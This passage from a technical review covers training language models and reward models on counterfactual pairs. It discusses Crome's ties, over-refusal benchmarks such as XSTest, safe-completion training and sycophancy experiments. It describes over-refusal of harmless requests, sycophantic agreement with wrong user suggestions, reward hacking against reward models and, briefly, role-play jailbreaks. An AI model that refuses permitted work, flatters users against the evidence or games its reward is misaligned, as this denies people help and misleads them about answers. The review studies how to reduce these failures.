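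Which attributes are relevant depends on the question. Format is relevant here because the user asked for a table, but for many questions it is a spurious feature. The reward model became considerably less accurate when Srivastava and colleagues built the pairs for every question around emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice.

Even a well-chosen edit can change more than it should. For example, the more accurate version of the losing answer is also longer, because it explains how the gases warm the planet. If edits that improve an answer usually add words, they strengthen the link between length and quality that the training is supposed to break.

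### Ties under an unrelated question

One remedy for a reward model's reliance on style is to add pairs that differ only in style. This requires knowing in advance which aspects of style the model relies on, and a rewrite meant to change only the style may also change the content.

Crome avoids both problems by changing the question instead. In one example, it takes two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, and attaches them to a question about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for serial cables. Neither answers the new question, so they should tie, whatever their length, layout or tone. Crome does this with the original answers and with the upgraded and degraded ones, so the ties also cover whatever the edits changed by accident.

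For a tie, the loss is

*L*(tie) = −½[log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)],

where *d* is the difference between the two scores. At *d* = 0, both logarithms are −0.69, so the loss is 0.69. At *d* = 2, they are −0.13 and −2.13, so the loss is 1.13. The loss is the same for *d* = −2, and zero is its lowest point. Small differences cost little (0.72 at *d* = 0.5), while large ones cost about half a point for each extra point of difference.

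The paper's formula for the combined loss subtracts this term instead of adding it. Minimising the formula as printed would push tied answers apart, since a difference of 2 would contribute −1.13 and a difference of 0 only −0.69. The text says that the aim is to bring the scores together, so this is presumably a misprint. The correct version is

*L* = *L*(preferences) + λ*L*(tie),

and Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1.

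### Why a reward model might need ties more than a classifier does

In the linear classifier described earlier, label-changing copies removed all the weight on the spurious feature, because the feature then appeared equally often with both labels. But a reward model learns from the difference between two scores. If both answers in a pair are equally long, length cancels out, and the pair gives no direct evidence about how length should affect the score.

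A small example shows how much this matters. Let the reward be a weighted sum of quality and length, and let the target be +1 if the first answer wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 for a tie. In ordinary comparisons, the gap in quality and the gap in length each equal the target plus independent noise with variance 1. In label-changing pairs, the quality gap behaves in the same way but the length gap is zero. In ties, the quality gap is zero and the length gap is as large on average as in ordinary comparisons. With equal numbers of each type, the weights that minimise the squared error are:

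| Training pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary and label-changing | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| Ordinary and ties | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| All three | 7/15 | 2/15 |

Label-changing pairs barely reduce the weight on length, while ties reduce it by more than half. If upgrades lengthen the answer as much as in ordinary comparisons, label-changing pairs don't help, and both weights stay at 1/3.

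A theorem in the 2025 version of the Crome paper gives only limited support for using label-changing pairs alone. Its main assumption is that each edit changes one relevant attribute and no irrelevant ones. Under this and other simplifying assumptions, a sparse regression (one that keeps as few weights as possible) recovers the true reward with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes. But the theorem covers training on the edited pairs alone. In practice, the ordinary comparisons remain in the training set and still reward length. Srivastava and colleagues also expect the main assumption to fail, which is why they add ties.

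The ties train the reward model to ignore length only when neither answer fits the question, so a flexible model could still reward length in relevant answers. The linear example rules this out by giving length the same weight for every question, so it probably makes ties look more useful than they are.

### Results

Srivastava and colleagues trained pairwise reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, starting from about 60,000 comparison pairs. They generated roughly twenty new pairs for each original pair and kept those that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original.

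Besides RewardBench, they used a test described in *reWordBench* (2025), which edits RewardBench examples in ways that leave the correct ranking unchanged. The edits include typos, paraphrases, extra quotation marks and the comment "# bad" after lines of correct code. Leading reward models all proved brittle under such edits. The test measures whether the model still picks the better answer, so a model that ignored everything would not pass. The original data weren't available, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the test themselves. These are the results, in per cent:

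| Reward model | RewardBench average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |

The RewardBench figures are averages over three training runs, whose results differed little. More data can't explain Crome's lead over RRM, since RRM stayed at 82.6% with 50% more training data and Crome still reached 86.0% with a third less. Crome also did more than copy Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that wrote its edits, which scored only 85.0% on RewardBench. The quality of the edits does matter, though. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote them, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench.

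Crome was also much better at choosing a correct answer over a longer wrong one. In 761 RewardBench examples, the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome picked the correct answer in 83.2% of these, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the ordinary reward model.

The effect on a language model's own answers was smaller. Gemma-2-9B's answers were about 4% shorter after training with Crome's scores than after training with scores from the ordinary reward model. With RRM, they were 6% longer than with the ordinary model, although RRM had shortened answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment. But Crome raised the length-corrected win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%, while RRM raised it to 56.2%.

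Crome also slowed a decline in safety but didn't stop it. Srivastava and colleagues had each reward model choose among answers to harmful prompts. As the number of answers increased from 2 to 32, the share of chosen answers that were harmful rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. The more answers there are, the more likely it is that one of them exploits a weakness in the reward model.

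### With and without ties

To find out what the ties contribute, Srivastava and colleagues trained one version of Crome on label-changing pairs without any ties, and others with different kinds of tie. One used paraphrases. Another rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, and treated the two as equal. The next table shows each version's lead over RRM in percentage points:

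| Pairs added to the ordinary comparisons | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-changing only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| With ties under unrelated questions | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| With paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| With matched-content ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
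| With unrelated-question and matched-content ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

Only the last version beat label-changing pairs alone on both tests. Paraphrase ties and matched-content ties slightly lowered the RewardBench average, and ties under unrelated questions lowered the score on reWordBench. These results don't support the claim by Srivastava and colleagues that all the versions with ties did better than the one without.

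The first row is the most direct evidence so far on whether label-changing pairs alone make a model over-sensitive. Every edit in reWordBench leaves the correct ranking unchanged, so an over-sensitive reward model should do badly on it. Yet the version without ties beat RRM by 9.2 points, and RRM had already beaten the ordinary reward model. Training on label-changing pairs apparently made the reward model less sensitive to changes that don't matter, as it did in the linear classifier. Adding matched-content ties reduced this sensitivity further, raising the score by another 3.3 points.

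On RewardBench, nearly all the benefit of ties under unrelated questions came from Chat-Hard, a set of difficult chat questions. Without these ties, Crome did only slightly better on Chat-Hard than the ordinary reward model, and paraphrase ties didn't help. Crome may have learned relevance to the question from these ties, rather than invariance to style. The same two answers have a winner under their own question but tie under a different one, so a reward model trained on both cases has to check the answers against the question. RRM also uses answers to other questions, and it too did much better than the ordinary reward model on Chat-Hard.

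If so, a tie of this kind is also half of a label-changing pair in which the question is the edited part, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of pair. Srivastava and colleagues don't say whether the five versions had the same amount of training data or whether they repeated the runs, so differences of a point or so on reWordBench may mean little. They also didn't train a version with ties and no label-changing edits, which would have tested the opposite case.

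### Where Crome lost ground

Crome was slightly less accurate (74.0%) than the ordinary reward model (74.6%) and RRM (75.2%) on held-out comparisons from its own training source. Film-review classifiers trained on edited copies lost a similarly small amount of accuracy on original reviews.

Crome also did worse on parts of RewardBench 2, a newer and harder test. On following precise instructions, it scored 31.9%, against 33.8% for the ordinary reward model and 37.5% for RRM. On maths, it scored 61.8%, against 63.9% and 66.1%. Crome's overall score was still the highest, at 63.6%, mainly because it did well on factual accuracy and safety. When Srivastava and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry form of the reward model instead of the pairwise one, Crome scored 3.3 points lower than RRM on Chat-Hard.

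Crome's largest loss was on a reWordBench edit that appends a wrong program to the correct one and the correct program to the wrong one, where its accuracy was 31.1 points below RRM's. The first program returns its result before the added code can run, so the ranking shouldn't change. Label-changing pairs might cause this kind of over-sensitivity by teaching a reward model to penalize every flaw, even mistakes in code that never runs. But two other versions of Crome scored higher than RRM on the same edit, the Bradley–Terry version by 0.6 points and a pairwise version based on another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 19.8 points.

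### Other ways to use the pairs

Crome's ties don't require a list of the reward model's biases, but the method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) starts from one that includes jargon and vagueness. For vagueness, a language model rewrites an answer to touch on many points without detail, then rewrites the vague version to be more specific at about the same length. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than either one with the original, keeps length roughly constant and ensures that both versions carry whatever traces the rewriting leaves. But it's not always clear which kind of pair the method produces. A vague answer is usually worse than a specific one, whereas jargon may suit an expert and confuse a beginner.

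The remedy in *reWordBench* is closer to pure invariance training. It adds a regularisation penalty during training that makes reward models more consistent under edits that preserve the ranking. Language models trained with these reward models also gave better answers, as judged by other language models. Language models also produced some of the edits, such as paraphrases, and only small manual checks confirmed that these kept the meaning.

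In a later paper, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues train a decoder to recover a prompt's intent from a candidate answer. They use the decoder's error to regularise the reward model, which should tie the score to what the user asked for. Crome may have learned something similar from unrelated questions, but this method doesn't require pairing answers with the wrong question.

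*HARVE* (2026) uses pairs to edit a reward model without further training. Its test set, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that exploits a weakness in reward models. The pairs cover 13 patterns of exploit, and eight reward models failed severely on some of them. The method uses a small number of pairs to find the directions in a reward model's internal representation that are associated with the exploits, then removes the part of the final scoring weights that points in those directions. This made the reward models harder to exploit than fine-tuning did and preserved their general ability. The pairs are label-changing, since the good answer deserves the higher score, but the method uses them to make the reward model ignore the features associated with the exploits.

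## Do refusals need both kinds of pair?

A language model should explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and refuse to explain how to kill a person. The two requests form a label-changing pair, where the label is the decision to answer or refuse. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request like the one about Python, usually because it looks like a harmful one.

Over-refusal can be either of the errors defined earlier, depending on the comparison. A model is under-sensitive if it refuses both a request it should refuse and a similar one it should answer, because its output stays the same when the correct decision changes. It is over-sensitive if it explains how to "stop" a Python process but refuses to explain how to "kill" one, because the two wordings ask for the same thing.

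Training a model only to refuse harmful requests can cause a lot of over-refusal. Adding harmless counterparts of those requests to the training data removes much of it, though the model then refuses slightly fewer harmful requests. There is much less evidence on label-preserving pairs.

### Safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions and historical events. The researchers made minimal edits to produce 200 clearly unsafe prompts, following the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. The unsafe prompts catch models that answer everything, which would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

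They read and classified every response by hand. Some were partial refusals, such as declining to discuss "killing" and then suggesting ways to pass the time at an airport. The table gives the percentage of full refusals, followed by the percentage of partial refusals. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's request.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
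|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0 / 21.6 | 99.5 / 0.5 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0 / 15.6 | 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 / 0.8 | 23.5 / 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 / 9.2 | 87.5 / 9.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 / 2.0 | 97.5 / 2.0 |

Llama 2 refused every unsafe prompt at least in part, so whenever it refused a safe one, it had failed to react to the edit that separates the two. The system prompts made the models more likely to refuse both safe and unsafe prompts, but not much better at telling them apart.

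Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning the models relied too much on particular words. If "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, a model could learn to refuse any request containing the word. They couldn't check this because the training data weren't public, but the problem resembles that of the sexism detectors that learned to flag "women".

### Training on refusals alone

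López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower decision in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted a model to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same topics. They acknowledge that where to draw this line is up to whoever deploys the model.

They started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and about 40,000 harmful political requests. The model wrote its own refusals under an instruction to refuse, and a classifier called WildGuard checked them. Some requests didn't produce a refusal at the first attempt, so the researchers retried them with stronger instructions. They then fine-tuned the model on the requests and refusals, with no harmless requests in the training set. These are the results after four passes through the data, in per cent:

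| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted political requests refused | 9.5 | 84.8 |
| Unsafe responses, average of three general safety tests | 26.3 | 0.1 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2.0 | 74.0 |

After training on political requests, the model gave almost no unsafe responses on other subjects in the general safety tests. Much of that improvement may come from the model now refusing most requests that look risky, so these tests alone could overstate the training's success.

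The 74% was the result of one-sided training data. Every example had the same correct decision, so a model that refused everything would have fitted the data perfectly. Label-changing pairs were not the cause, because the training set had none.

### Adding the other side of the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues also had a program write two variants of each harmful training request. One is a harmful paraphrase, which the model should still refuse, so it forms a label-preserving pair with the original. The other is a benign request on the same subject, which the model should answer, so that pair is label-changing. In one example, the benign request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for a text condemning the force's actions as malicious. These requests share a subject but little wording, so the edits are larger than in XSTest.

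For testing, the researchers made 1,539 new pairs of harmful and benign requests from an earlier batch of prompts. They compared models trained with and without 4,986 benign counterparts. This was a separate experiment from the one that produced the 74%:

| | Without benign counterparts | With benign counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |

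With the counterparts, the model wrongly refused 64 benign requests instead of 507, but failed to refuse 189 harmful ones instead of 125. Whether this is better overall depends on how much harm the 64 additional answers to harmful requests would do. The paper doesn't report how often the model got both decisions in a pair right, but the formula from earlier gives 59–67% of pairs without the counterparts and 84–88% with them.

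The effect also appeared in a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its refusal rate fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on benign requests and from 85.3% to 81.0% on harmful ones. In the matching comparison for Qwen3-8B, the refusal rate on benign requests fell from 53.0% to 4.6%.

But the benefit did not extend to safe XSTest prompts. In these two comparisons, the refusal rate on those prompts stayed at 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and rose slightly for the other model, from 18.0% to 19.2%. The models apparently learned where the political boundary lies from benign counterparts of political requests, but learned little about other safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

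Other harmless data reduced over-refusal on XSTest more. With 5,000 general harmless requests in the training mix, one version of Qwen3-8B refused 15.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. The figure fell to 5.2% when the researchers replaced the answers to those requests, which came from another source, with Qwen3-8B's own. Adding nearly 12,000 harmless requests with alarming wording also reduced over-refusal on XSTest. However, those requests cover 18 types, including all ten of XSTest's, so the model had been trained on the kinds of prompt in the test.

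López-Ávila and colleagues caution that their datasets are not perfectly matched, so the comparisons don't isolate causes. For example, the runs with benign counterparts had about 5,000 more training examples. Extra harmless data probably can't explain the whole effect, because the model that refused 53.0% of benign political requests had already trained on the 5,000 general benign requests. Chance is also unlikely to explain a drop that large, because refusals of benign requests changed by at most 6.5 points when the researchers repeated three of their training runs with a different random seed. Refusals of harmful requests changed by up to 3.1 points in those repeats, so the 4.2-point drop in those refusals is less certain.

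The experiment didn't compare runs with and without the harmful paraphrases. It therefore supports adding label-changing counterparts to refusal data, but it can't show whether label-preserving pairs are also needed.

### Why close counterparts work better

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, made counterparts closer to the originals by having GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it "legally and securely". A version of Llama 3 without built-in refusals refused 3.6% of these edited requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

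The researchers then compared two ways of adding harmless examples to the refusal data. One used about 22,000 ordinary instructions from a collection called Alpaca, and the other used only 248 edited counterparts. The table gives refusal rates on three sets of harmless prompts, and the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, in per cent:

| Training | Ordinary requests refused | Alarming but harmless requests refused | School maths problems refused | Harmful requests not refused |
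|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 85.7 |
| Refusals and 22,000 ordinary instructions | 57.2 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 1.4 |
| Refusals and 248 counterparts | 21.1 | 59.2 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

The counterparts did far better with about a hundredth of the data, though the model trained on them still refused more harmless requests than it had before training. The model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions refused nearly every school maths problem, which makes it a strangely weak baseline, so the counterparts' advantage may be smaller than the table suggests.

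A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the counterparts. When Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the counterparts to drop one detail, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. When GPT-4o could drop any number of details, they rose to 60.3%. Harmless examples evidently helped most when they stayed close to the harmful ones. However, the model also failed to refuse more harmful requests with the close counterparts, at 8.0% compared with 3.5% and 4.2% for the looser versions.

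Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Training a model to refuse a request *x* changes the probability that it refuses another request *x*′. To a first approximation, the change is proportional to *K*(*x*′, *x*), which measures how similarly the model's responses to the two requests depend on its parameters. They found that *K* was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and that ordinary safety training left it about the same. Training the model to refuse harmful requests therefore also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

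Their remedy is a separate stage before safety training. It uses a contrastive loss, as PairCFR does, to separate harmful requests from harmless look-alikes in the model's internal representations. They used 250 safe XSTest prompts and 500 harmful requests from another collection, which formed two contrasting groups rather than matched pairs. For comparison, they also added the XSTest prompts to the safety training data as ordinary examples with answers.

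The next table gives the refusal rate for harmless look-alikes, averaged over four tests other than XSTest, followed by the share of responses to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe. Both are in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary safety training | Look-alikes added as examples | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23 / 72 | 23 / 77 | 12 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 / 95 | 23 / 95 | 12 / 94 |
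| Llama-3-8B | 18 / 93 | 18 / 91 | 9 / 91 |

Adding the look-alikes as examples helped only one of the three models, while the contrastive stage roughly halved refusals in all three. Garg and colleagues' penalty for toxic-comment detectors had a similar advantage over labelled copies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the contrastive stage trained the models much more heavily on the look-alikes. The 250 look-alikes made up a third of the prompts in that stage but only about 1% of the safety training data. The contrastive stage also hurt the two larger models' answers, which a language model judge chose over those of the ordinarily trained models only about 46% of the time.

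### Do refusals survive a paraphrase?

All these results concern edits that change the correct decision. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) instead examines cases where a model answers one wording of a harmless request but refuses another. The researchers generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts from existing collections and filtered the results, which left about 10,000 prompts.

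An overall refusal rate can't reveal this kind of inconsistency. Suppose 1,000 harmless requests each have six wordings, and a model refuses 279 of the 6,000 prompts, or 4.65%. It could be refusing every wording of about 46 requests, which would be consistent, or one wording each of 279 requests. In the second case, its decision would depend on the wording for about 28% of the requests.

Counting the requests that get mixed decisions would settle the matter, but Anonto and colleagues report a more complicated measure, the "confusion rate". For each refused prompt, they find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. They then score how much the refused prompt differs from these in the model's representations of the words, the probabilities the model assigns to the words, and how unpredictable the whole text is for the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that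 score at least 0.75.

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of the prompts (4.65% and 4.66%), but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. The researchers conclude that Qwen's refusals are much more consistent. The figures only weakly support this, because the score doesn't count changes of decision. A high score could also mean that the refused and accepted prompts were less alike to begin with. The paraphrase filter was also fairly loose, so some paraphrases may have changed the request.

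The test also covers only harmless prompts and models that had already been trained. It shows why refusals need label-preserving tests, but not whether training on label-preserving pairs would make refusals more stable.

### Answers between refusing and complying

Some requests don't clearly fall on either side of the boundary. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 16,000 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, and had language models write answers for training. Each answer distinguishes safe from unsafe readings of the request, helps with the safe ones and warns about the unsafe ones.

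They fine-tuned several base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 of these prompts and answers. For Llama-3-8B, adding these raised the share of harmless prompts that received a useful answer from 57.4% to 98.8% on the researchers' own test, and from 44.6% to 64.7% on a test from another source. Safety didn't decline; on one set of harmful requests, the share of acceptable responses went from 94.7% to 95.6%.

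The added prompts had a different effect on models trained to reason step by step. Llama-3-8B responded acceptably to 32.9% of the same harmful requests without the added prompts and to 97.8% with them. All the added prompts were harmless, so the model presumably learned caution from the warnings in the answers.

The scoring makes this method look better than it is, though, because Zhang and colleagues count a cautious partial answer as a success for both harmless and harmful requests. A model that gave such an answer to every request would score 100% on both kinds without distinguishing between them, and the training answers teach models to respond this way. The near-perfect scores show that the models avoided flat refusals and dangerous detail, but not that they recognised which requests were harmless.

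OpenAI's training objective includes answers between refusal and full compliance. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that must either refuse or comply depends too heavily on what a prompt implies about the user's intent. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical information. It fully answered one and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious.

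Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *s* is a safety score from 0 to 1 and *h* is a helpfulness score on the same scale. An answer also counts as helpful if it explains a refusal well or suggests a safe alternative. Suppose a detailed answer would be very helpful but seriously unsafe (*h* = 1, *s* = 0), a flat refusal safe but nearly useless (*h* = 0.1, *s* = 1), and a general overview safe and fairly useful (*h* = 0.6, *s* = 1). Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. If details would be safe, a full answer earns 1.

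Yuan and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with safe completions and one with refusals. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training data were the same. Human reviewers compared the two models' responses to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from a random sample of 2,000 ChatGPT prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%, and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses.

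Despite its gains elsewhere, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour in a larger automated evaluation. The researchers think the extra failures were mostly less serious.

Safe completions are an alternative to training on pairs in borderline cases, where a small change in a request might call for slightly less detail rather than a refusal. The model still has to tell similar requests apart, because OpenAI's policy requires a refusal when the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. The evaluation had no matched pairs, so it can't show how often the model changed its answer when it shouldn't have, or failed to change it when it should.

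## When should personal details and user opinions change an answer?

Suppose a 55-year-old woman asks a language model which cancer screenings to have. If we change "woman" to "man", the correct answer changes, because men and women are at risk of different cancers. If the same person asks whether to bring up a promotion before or after an annual review, the advice should stay the same after that edit. A model therefore has to determine from the request whether the person's sex matters.

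A model should likewise keep a correct answer when a user only says "I think it's B", but change its answer when given a document showing that it is wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Much of the training against it has used only label-preserving pairs, and several experiments have measured the drawbacks of this approach.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

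Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant addition as it responds to the clean prompt. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, did this in three steps. They had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions, added a user's suggested answer to each question, and then fine-tuned the model to give its original response to the new version. If *x* is the clean prompt, *x*′ the prompt with the suggestion and *y* the model's own response to *x*, the loss is

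*L* = −log *P*(*y* | *x*′).

Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the model provides its own targets.

Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made GPT-3.5 choose it 23 percentage points more often than it otherwise would. The effect fell to 3 points after consistency training and to 16 after a similar amount of training without suggestions. For eight kinds of misleading cue that were not in the training data, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27.

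Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models and compared it with a version that matches internal activations instead of words. When users suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided it 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after training to match words and 80.1% after training to match activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 86.0% to 89.2% and 86.7% respectively. Across five models, accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most 2.5 points.

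The same method had a larger drawback when Irpan and colleagues used it against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. Matching words cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests resembling such attacks that Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers had left harmless counterparts to the jailbreaks out of the training data, and they expect that adding them would reduce the problem.

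Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani found that this training can make an existing fault worse.

### Do trained models still accept a correct suggestion?

Chua, Irpan and their colleagues measured sycophancy only with wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored users altogether would have scored perfectly. Chua and colleagues found a hint of this problem on tasks such as copying a text exactly, mistakes included, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after their training and to 49.5% after the control training.

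In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared how consistency training affects models' responses to correct and wrong suggestions. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four versions of the method. For questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, they suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, depending on the version.

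This happens because a model can satisfy the training objective by ignoring every suggestion. About 80% of the suggestions in training were wrong. The target was the model's own answer, which often disagreed with the suggestion even when the suggestion was right. Gupta and colleagues tried choosing targets according to whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly weakened the training's effect.

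This test is demanding because "I believe the answer is B" looks the same whether or not B is correct. A model can tell the difference only by using what it knows about the question, and it had got these questions wrong. Ignoring unsupported suggestions may therefore be reasonable, even if the model misses some correct ones, but ignoring evidence would be much harder to defend.

### Pressure and evidence

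*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested user pressure and evidence separately. After a model had answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" After a model had answered incorrectly, it received a reference note with evidence for the correct answer. The researchers trained models on pairs of better and worse replies to resist the pressure, accept the evidence, or do both.

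The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Each cell gives the percentage-point change in how often the model gave in to pressure, followed by the percentage-point change in how often it corrected itself after seeing evidence. A good result is a negative number followed by a positive one.

| Training | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | Maths (AQuA) |
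|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −26.6 / +0.1 | −41.9 / +9.6 | −32.9 / −53.7 | −25.9 / −18.3 |
| Accept evidence | +20.7 / +7.8 | −26.4 / +11.5 | +4.2 / −12.5 | +11.7 / +15.0 |
| Both | −20.8 / +11.9 | −46.9 / +13.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

Training only to resist pressure severely harmed performance on fact-checking but improved both behaviours on obscure facts. In maths, the model's rate of correcting itself fell by 53.2 points when the user presented a note as a personal opinion, compared with 18.3 points when the same note was not presented that way. The model had apparently learned to distrust the user, even when the user had a good argument.

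Training on both kinds of message improved both behaviours on three of the four datasets. It worked less well for Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in to pressure before training but gave in more often afterwards on three of the four datasets.

### Training to resist, to accept, or both

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, got a clearer benefit from training on both. They had two language models discuss trivia questions and generate several alternative replies at each turn. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, and it also received all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. When two alternatives gave different answers, the one with more points became the preferred example for training.

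Persuasion-balanced training uses equal numbers of examples that teach a model to keep a correct answer and examples that teach it to give up a wrong one. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on each kind alone.

They tested the models on new discussions. In half, the model had a correct answer and heard a case for a wrong one. In the other half, it had a wrong answer and heard a case for the correct one. Each cell gives accuracy on the first half, followed by accuracy on the second, in per cent:

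| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 / 65.6 | 27.1 / 59.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 |
| Accept only | 20.9 / 62.6 | 27.6 / 57.4 | 41.7 / 66.2 |
| Resist only | 64.7 / 22.4 | 54.7 / 19.4 | 50.7 / 13.7 |
| Both | 53.0 / 59.2 | 61.7 / 60.2 | 80.4 / 68.7 |

Few other experiments train the same models on each kind of example separately and on both together, then measure both errors. Training only to resist cut the models' acceptance of correct answers by 40 to 48 points. The image classifiers made the equivalent error when they kept their answer after the digit had changed. Training only to accept raised acceptance in just the largest model, which also became worse at resisting.

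For both Llama models, balanced training gave the best result on both halves of the test. Mistral accepted correct answers slightly less often, but its overall accuracy rose from 45.4% to 56.1%.

After training only to resist, the 70-billion-parameter model got worse at resisting on average, although results varied widely between runs. In some runs, it learned to refuse to answer at all. The problem with resist-only training also shows up when a user asks "Are you sure?" The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after the question. The resist-only model's accuracy barely changed, but it was only 43.9% before the question. The balanced model's accuracy went from 73.2% to 73.4%.

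Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested which features predict when a balanced model switches answers. Two of them were enough to predict about 96% of its decisions, namely the probability the model gave its original answer and the probability it gave the alternative. So the model seems to choose whichever answer it gives the higher probability. That works well for trivia, but the model would presumably still tend to reject a correction that is true but surprising.

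Newer models still face the trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Opus 5 resisted users better, but it hardly distinguished between a user and a more credible source. The size of the trade-off also depends on the test. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a bare challenge can help a model correct itself if the model has room to reason before it answers.

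### Invariant, dependent and agnostic pairs

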